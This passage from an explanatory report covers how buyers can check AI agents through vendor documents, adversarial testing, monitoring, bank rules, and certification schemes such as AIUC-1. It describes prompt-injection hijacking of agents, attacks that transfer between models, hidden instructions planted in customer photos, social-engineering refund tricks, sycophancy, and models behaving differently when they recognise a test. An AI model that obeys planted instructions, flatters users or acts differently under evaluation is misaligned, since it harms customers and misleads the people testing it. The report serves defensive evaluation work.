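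In CAISI's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older attacks fairly well, and the best of them succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, using some of the tasks and keeping others back for the test. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the tasks kept back. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including travel and banking, so a thief may not need to know much about the insurer's systems.

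The thief could also develop an attack on a well-defended public model and try it on the insurer's assistant only once. In the competition, attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, while the reverse was not true. The insurer can use the same pattern in its own test by including attacks that have already beaten strong models.

A fixed list of known attacks is still useful because an assistant that fails it is plainly unsafe, but passing it shows much less. Measuring the effort a successful attack takes, such as the number of variants or hours a skilled tester needs, would be more informative. An insurer might accept an assistant that took a week to break and reject one that took ten minutes, even if both passed the list.

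### Testing the right version

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven chatbots on voters' questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's reporting, 13.9% of the answers given in October about how to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong on one question in three, Microsoft's Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten.

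Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web version, according to the original NPR article, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). If so, the objection explains little of Claude's error rate. It was still a reasonable objection, and the nonprofit could answer it only because it had tested both the developer interface and the web version.

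The same difficulty came up in 2024, when about 50 experts tested five models on election questions. They too used developer interfaces, and acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these don't always give the same answers as the public websites. Developer interfaces are popular because testers can use them to send thousands of questions automatically.

Anthropic's objection has the opposite implication for the insurer. A start-up that uses Claude through the developer interface may not get the website's safeguards, so testing the consumer chatbot could make the start-up's product look better than it is. The insurer avoids this problem by testing the finished assistant through the same screen its customers will use.

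Results on the same subject can also differ because the questions differ. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) described a study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. That is more than twice the rate in the voting test, but the study's questions treated elections as a news topic, while the voting test covered the practical steps of voting. The lower rate in the voting test therefore does not show that chatbots had improved by November.

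Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, so a failure rate measured on artificial cases may not hold for real customers. This weakness affects even tests of the finished product and is hard to remove.

### Trials, repeats and monitoring

The insurer can deal with some of these limits by trying the assistant on real claims before relying on it. For a month, the assistant could draft replies and propose actions while employees continued to make every decision, and the insurer would compare its output with the employees' work. Real claims contain the handwritten bills, confused customers and odd policies that a test designer wouldn't think of, and they give the assistant fewer clues that it is being tested. Comparing 1,000 claims at five minutes each would take about 83 hours of staff time.

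Public tests can help the insurer decide which products to put through such a trial. Some now resemble the work of particular trades. Artificial Analysis lists one that checks whether models can piece together long, fragmented medical records, as insurance claims reviewers must. CAISI has also publicly released its improvements to the hijacking test. But a trial on ordinary claims will contain few or no attacks, so the insurer still has to add its own.

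The insurer should repeat the tests whenever the start-up changes the upstream model or the instructions. The number of conversations it needs depends on the size of the change it wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 5%, it would need about 600 conversations with each version. It should also keep some questions secret and replace them from time to time. Since October 2026, 60% of Artificial Analysis's main index has depended on private questions or answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

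After the purchase, the insurer can monitor real use. If employees review 300 random conversations a month, they have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of conversations, but only a 26% chance of seeing one that affects 0.1%. OpenAI spotted the GPT-4o problem within days, but it had hundreds of millions of users, and a start-up with a few thousand customers may not notice a fault as quickly. Customer ratings are a poor substitute for a random sample because customers can rate sycophantic answers highly, as OpenAI discovered.

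Harmful actions are easier to monitor than bad advice, since an agent's deletions and payments appear in a log. Suppose the insurer has an employee approve each deletion before it happens. Each review then also serves as a test of the agent, scored by the employee. After 3,000 correct deletions in a row, the insurer could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 go wrong, and might decide to stop checking each one. If the start-up then replaced the upstream model, the insurer would have to restart the count.

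## Schemes that combine documents with testing

The insurer can restart its count after a model change only if it knows about the change. It usually has to learn this from the start-up, so even a buyer that trusts only test results needs some paperwork. Bank regulators, insurers and a new certification scheme for AI agents have each tried to combine paperwork with testing.

### What a test can't show from outside

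If a tester deletes a conversation with the assistant, it disappears from the screen, but the tester can't see whether the start-up keeps a copy or uses it to train a model. The tester also can't reliably identify the upstream model by asking, because a model may give the wrong name. Testing won't show how the start-up announces updates, or who will respond if the assistant starts deleting valid claims on a Sunday night.

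If a tester gets the assistant to delete a claim, the assistant has permission to delete claims. But a refusal doesn't prove that it lacks permission, because it may have declined just that once. The start-up can settle the question by showing the insurer the assistant's account settings, and the tester can then concentrate on what the assistant can do.

Buyers who don't get such facts in writing may never learn them. Kuehnert and colleagues cite an earlier study based on public-records requests to 42 American agencies, which consistently lacked basic information about the AI systems they used, such as what data the developers had trained them on.

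The insurer can write the most important answers, such as a promise not to train on customers' conversations, into the contract.

### Bank rules for purchased models

Banks have long bought statistical models, for example to estimate which borrowers will default. American regulators have advised banks since 2011 to validate their models, which means checking that they perform as expected. The current version of this advice, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, dates from April 2026. Under it, a bank should normally validate a purchased model before using it, and can do this itself or hire an outside firm. The bank should then keep monitoring the results, though the guidance sets no fixed interval. If a model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default and 5% do, the bank may have to adjust or replace it.

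Under the guidance, banks should use both documents and tests. A bank should find out how the vendor designed the model and what data it used. The vendor may keep some of this secret, but the bank can still compare the model's predictions with what borrowers did.

However, the guidance does not cover products like the insurer's assistant. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agents, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It is also mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank just for not following it. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI and agents.

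The OCC (2026) addressed these systems in November, in a framework for its examiners. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. It bases risk on the consequences of a failure rather than on how sophisticated the system is, so a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts text for staff. The framework creates no new requirements, but a bank may record what an agent can access and do, both before deployment and after any material change, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

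Examiners currently rely heavily on questions. Tolomia (2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination, mainly to find out what banks are doing. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks and that their umbrella group has published the questions and documents examiners may use.

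Loan models are also easier to validate than assistants. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, so the bank learns whether the prediction was right, whereas an assistant's bad advice can go unnoticed. The Federal Reserve's guidance includes no figures on whether banks that validate their models have fewer failures, so it is better evidence that regulators consider validation practical than that validation works.

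### AIUC-1 and insurers that test

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents launched in 2025, comes closer to what the insurer needs. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a start-up that also sells insurance for agents. Security executive Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard covers prompt injection and unauthorised actions, which SOC 2 does not.

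To get the certificate, a vendor chooses an AIUC-accredited auditor, who reviews its policies and collects evidence once a year. AIUC tests the agent itself and repeats the tests at least quarterly. These tests include thousands of simulated attacks, according to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with one of AIUC's founders and an auditor. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's listing, lists 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls.

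A vendor with good policies should therefore fail if its agent readily follows hidden instructions, though the same vendor could still get an ISO 42001 certificate. Quarterly tests also suit a product that changes often, although an update released the day after a test could go unexamined for three months.

An AIUC-1 certificate may not cover the product the buyer gets. Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data to include. A start-up could certify an assistant that only reads claims and sell the insurer one that also deletes them. Documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and harm to society. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results.

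Attackers in CAISI's competition hijacked each of the 13 leading models at least once, so a standard that any agent can meet probably has to tolerate some successful attacks. A buyer therefore needs to know how many attacks succeeded and what they achieved, although the podcast's summary describes the thousands of attacks as a test that a vendor either passes or fails.

Many of the companies involved make money from certification. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Firms such as Schellman and BSI sell the audits, and consultancies sell help preparing for them. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and contributed to the 2008 financial crisis with inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because they lose money if certified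 agents cause losses.

The reply is partly convincing, since the scanning services that passed a faulty online shop had no such stake in its safety. But the strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. The insurance runs through Lloyd's of London, according to the podcast's summary, and members of that insurance market may carry much of the risk. The incentive also covers only harms that lead to claims, so an insurer has little financial reason to test for sycophancy.

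No one appears to have published a comparison of how often certified and uncertified agents fail. AIUC is well placed to produce one because it has test results and will have insurance claims to compare them with, but it would need to include applicants that failed certification.

Other insurers also test AI products before covering them. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers at Lloyd's were offering cover developed by Armilla, a start-up, for losses caused by mistakes in AI tools. Armilla assesses the model first, and the policy can pay out if the model later performs much worse. This requires a measurement of the model's initial performance, which a buyer could ask to see. But the policy might not pay out if the model performed poorly in the first assessment and has not got worse since. An insured product may also still be high-risk, because the insurer only has to find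 a price for the risk.

### Audits of upstream developers

Neither the insurer nor the start-up can inspect how the upstream company trained its model or whether it left embarrassing tests out of its reports. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by Miles Brundage, proposes that outside auditors check both, using confidential information. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes such audits. The paper sets out four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited examination of a system to continuous checks by methods that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. It recommends the lowest level for frontier developers in general and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The levels are still a proposal and have no record of results yet.

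Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model when the documents it has requested don't settle whether the developer complies, or when it is investigating serious risks. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Act sets no schedule for these evaluations, which examine the upstream model rather than the start-up's assistant.

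### Matching the check to the risk

| Risk | Most suitable check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor trains on customers' data or keeps it too long | Written answer and contract term | A tester can't see what happens on the vendor's servers |
| Thief steals data from the vendor's systems | Audit report and outside scan | Each covers parts of the network that the other misses |
| Agent has more permissions than it needs | Account settings, then attempts at forbidden actions | A refusal doesn't prove that the agent lacks the permission |
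| Upstream model changes without warning | Contract term and regular retests | Retests may catch a change that the vendor didn't announce |
| Jailbreak | Test by attackers who adapt | A policy doesn't show how often attacks succeed |
| Prompt injection | Test with hidden instructions, and limits on permissions | Limits reduce the harm when an attack gets through |
| Sycophancy | Test with pretend customers, and review of real conversations | Satisfied customers may not report it |
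| Slow response to an incident | Named contact, contract term and a rehearsal | The test environment has no real emergencies |

Documents alone are enough only in the first row. In several others, a document tells the tester where to look.

### A refund agent from first question to retest

An online furniture shop with 30 employees wants an AI agent that can answer customers and issue refunds. The shop receives about 5,000 refund requests a year, averaging $80 each. It gives refunds within 30 days of delivery, or later if the item arrived damaged. The shop asks the vendor questions first because the answers will determine what it tests. All the answers and results here are invented.

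| The shop's question | The vendor's answer | What the shop does about it |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent do without approval? | Refund up to $200, give store credit and change delivery addresses | Tests store credit and address changes as well as refunds |
| What enforces the $200 limit? | The payment system checks each refund | Tests whether a customer can get several refunds for one item |
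| What does the agent read? | Messages, customers' photographs and couriers' notes | Hides instructions in all three |
| Which upstream model do you use? | A fixed version, until its developer retires it | Tests that version and plans to test its replacement |
| Do you train on our customers' messages? | No | Puts the answer in the contract |
| Who responds to incidents? | An engineer, on weekdays | Checks that its own staff can turn off refunds |

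The shop had worried only about refunds until it read the first answer. A thief who changes a delivery address could get a $900 sofa, which is more than the agent can refund.

Before signing, the shop tries the agent on a practice copy with a dummy payment system. Employees adapt 300 past requests, half of which qualify for a refund. They also act as dishonest customers, and make the payment system respond slowly in 20 conversations.

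The agent makes the right decision on 291 of the 300 ordinary requests. It refuses six customers who qualify and pays three of the 150 who don't. That is an error rate of 2% on requests that don't qualify, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as about 6%. If 1,000 of the shop's yearly requests don't qualify, the agent would pay 20 to 60 wrongful refunds, costing $1,600 to $4,800, which the shop can accept.

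The other results are worse. Eleven of 40 dishonest customers get a refund by claiming that a manager promised them one. That 28% failure rate could rise if customers share the trick online, so the shop can't rely on it for budgeting. In seven of the 20 slow conversations, the agent treats the first payment as failed and sends a second. The vendor hadn't known about this fault, so it couldn't have disclosed it on a form.

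The vendor changes the payment system to reject a second refund for the same item, and stops the agent from acting on a promise unless an employee has recorded it. It also requires approval for address changes and for refunds and store credit beyond a combined $2,000 a day. A thief who discovers a new trick on Friday evening can then take at most $6,000 by the end of Sunday. The shop repeats the failed tests with fresh examples, and the agent passes.

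The contract makes the vendor's written answers binding and says who pays for wrongful refunds. It also gives the shop these rights:

- 14 days' notice before the vendor changes the upstream model, the agent's instructions or its tools, with access to the new version for testing
- Permission to test the agent at any time, including by attacking it, and to keep the records
- A report within two days of any serious incident, including one at another customer that uses the same agent

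If the vendor has to fix a dangerous fault at once, the shop can accept same-day notice, as long as it can require approval for every refund until it has tested the new version.

After the shop signs, its employees approve all refunds for the first month. That is about 14 requests a day, or half an hour's work at two minutes each. The shop then lets the agent pay small refunds by itself and reviews a random sample.

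The shop repeats the full test when the product gets a new upstream model, tool or permission, or after a serious incident at this shop or another. When the shop changes its refund rules, it needs new test requests because some of the expected answers will be out of date. For a minor change in wording, the shop runs a short set of requests first and continues to the full test only if the results look different. An unexplained rise in refunds is also a reason to test, since the vendor may not have announced every change.

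### Who can afford to test

Many small buyers couldn't spare the staff to run their own tests, or wouldn't know how to hide an instruction in a photograph. Vendors would also need more staff. If 500 customers each wanted a practice copy and two days of an engineer's help, the vendor would need 1,000 working days, more than four engineers' work for a year. A rule that every customer must run its own full test would favour big buyers and big vendors.

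*Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), a draft plan for a shared certification scheme, says that many American banks review the same vendors separately, which particularly burdens small community banks. Under the plan, an independent assessor would examine a vendor or product once and many banks would use the result, though each bank would still be responsible for its own decisions. Lucy (2026), in *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks*, reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, is in early discussions with trade groups about a standards body of this kind.

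Regulators may make this easier. They have proposed guidance that would acknowledge that banks can share this work through consortia or standard-setting bodies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). In the proposal, they also criticise "check-the-box exercises". They are taking comments until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026).

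Sharing a test greatly reduces what each customer pays. If a thorough test costs $100,000, few small shops could afford it alone, but 500 customers could split it for $200 each. The shared test could cover the parts that are the same for every customer, such as the upstream model, the vendor's filters and the agent's resistance to hidden instructions in its standard configuration.

It could not cover the furniture shop's refund rules or the permissions the shop chose, but testing those takes less technical skill. An employee who handles refunds can write 50 realistic requests in an afternoon and already knows the right answers, though 50 requests will reveal only common faults. A shop that can't do this testing can keep approving each refund itself, which takes half an hour a day.

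Buyers could still rely on a certificate without reading the shared report behind it. Under the bank plan, an assessment "may include" technical testing alongside questionnaires and reviews of evidence, so a certificate might rest entirely on documents. The public register would list details such as the scope, dates and assessor, but the plan doesn't mention failure rates. Regulators would also accept a bank's reliance on the certificate when it takes on a vendor, which would save small banks work but give them little reason to read the report.

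The plan hasn't settled how to fund the scheme. If vendors choose and pay their assessors, they may prefer lenient ones, as online shops can with their scanners. To avoid this, buyers could pay for tests jointly, or the scheme could assign assessors to vendors.

One bad shared report would mislead all 500 customers, but a public collection of full reports would make copied audits easier to spot.

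AIUC-1's audit report is about 100 pages long, according to Zeno.FM, and a shop with 30 employees is unlikely to read that much. The first page of any shared report should therefore give the version and tools tested, the date, who paid, and the number of attempts and failures for each kind of attack. The shop can also decide in advance what result would stop the purchase, such as an agent that obeys more than 2 in 100 hidden instructions, but someone still has to check the report for that result.
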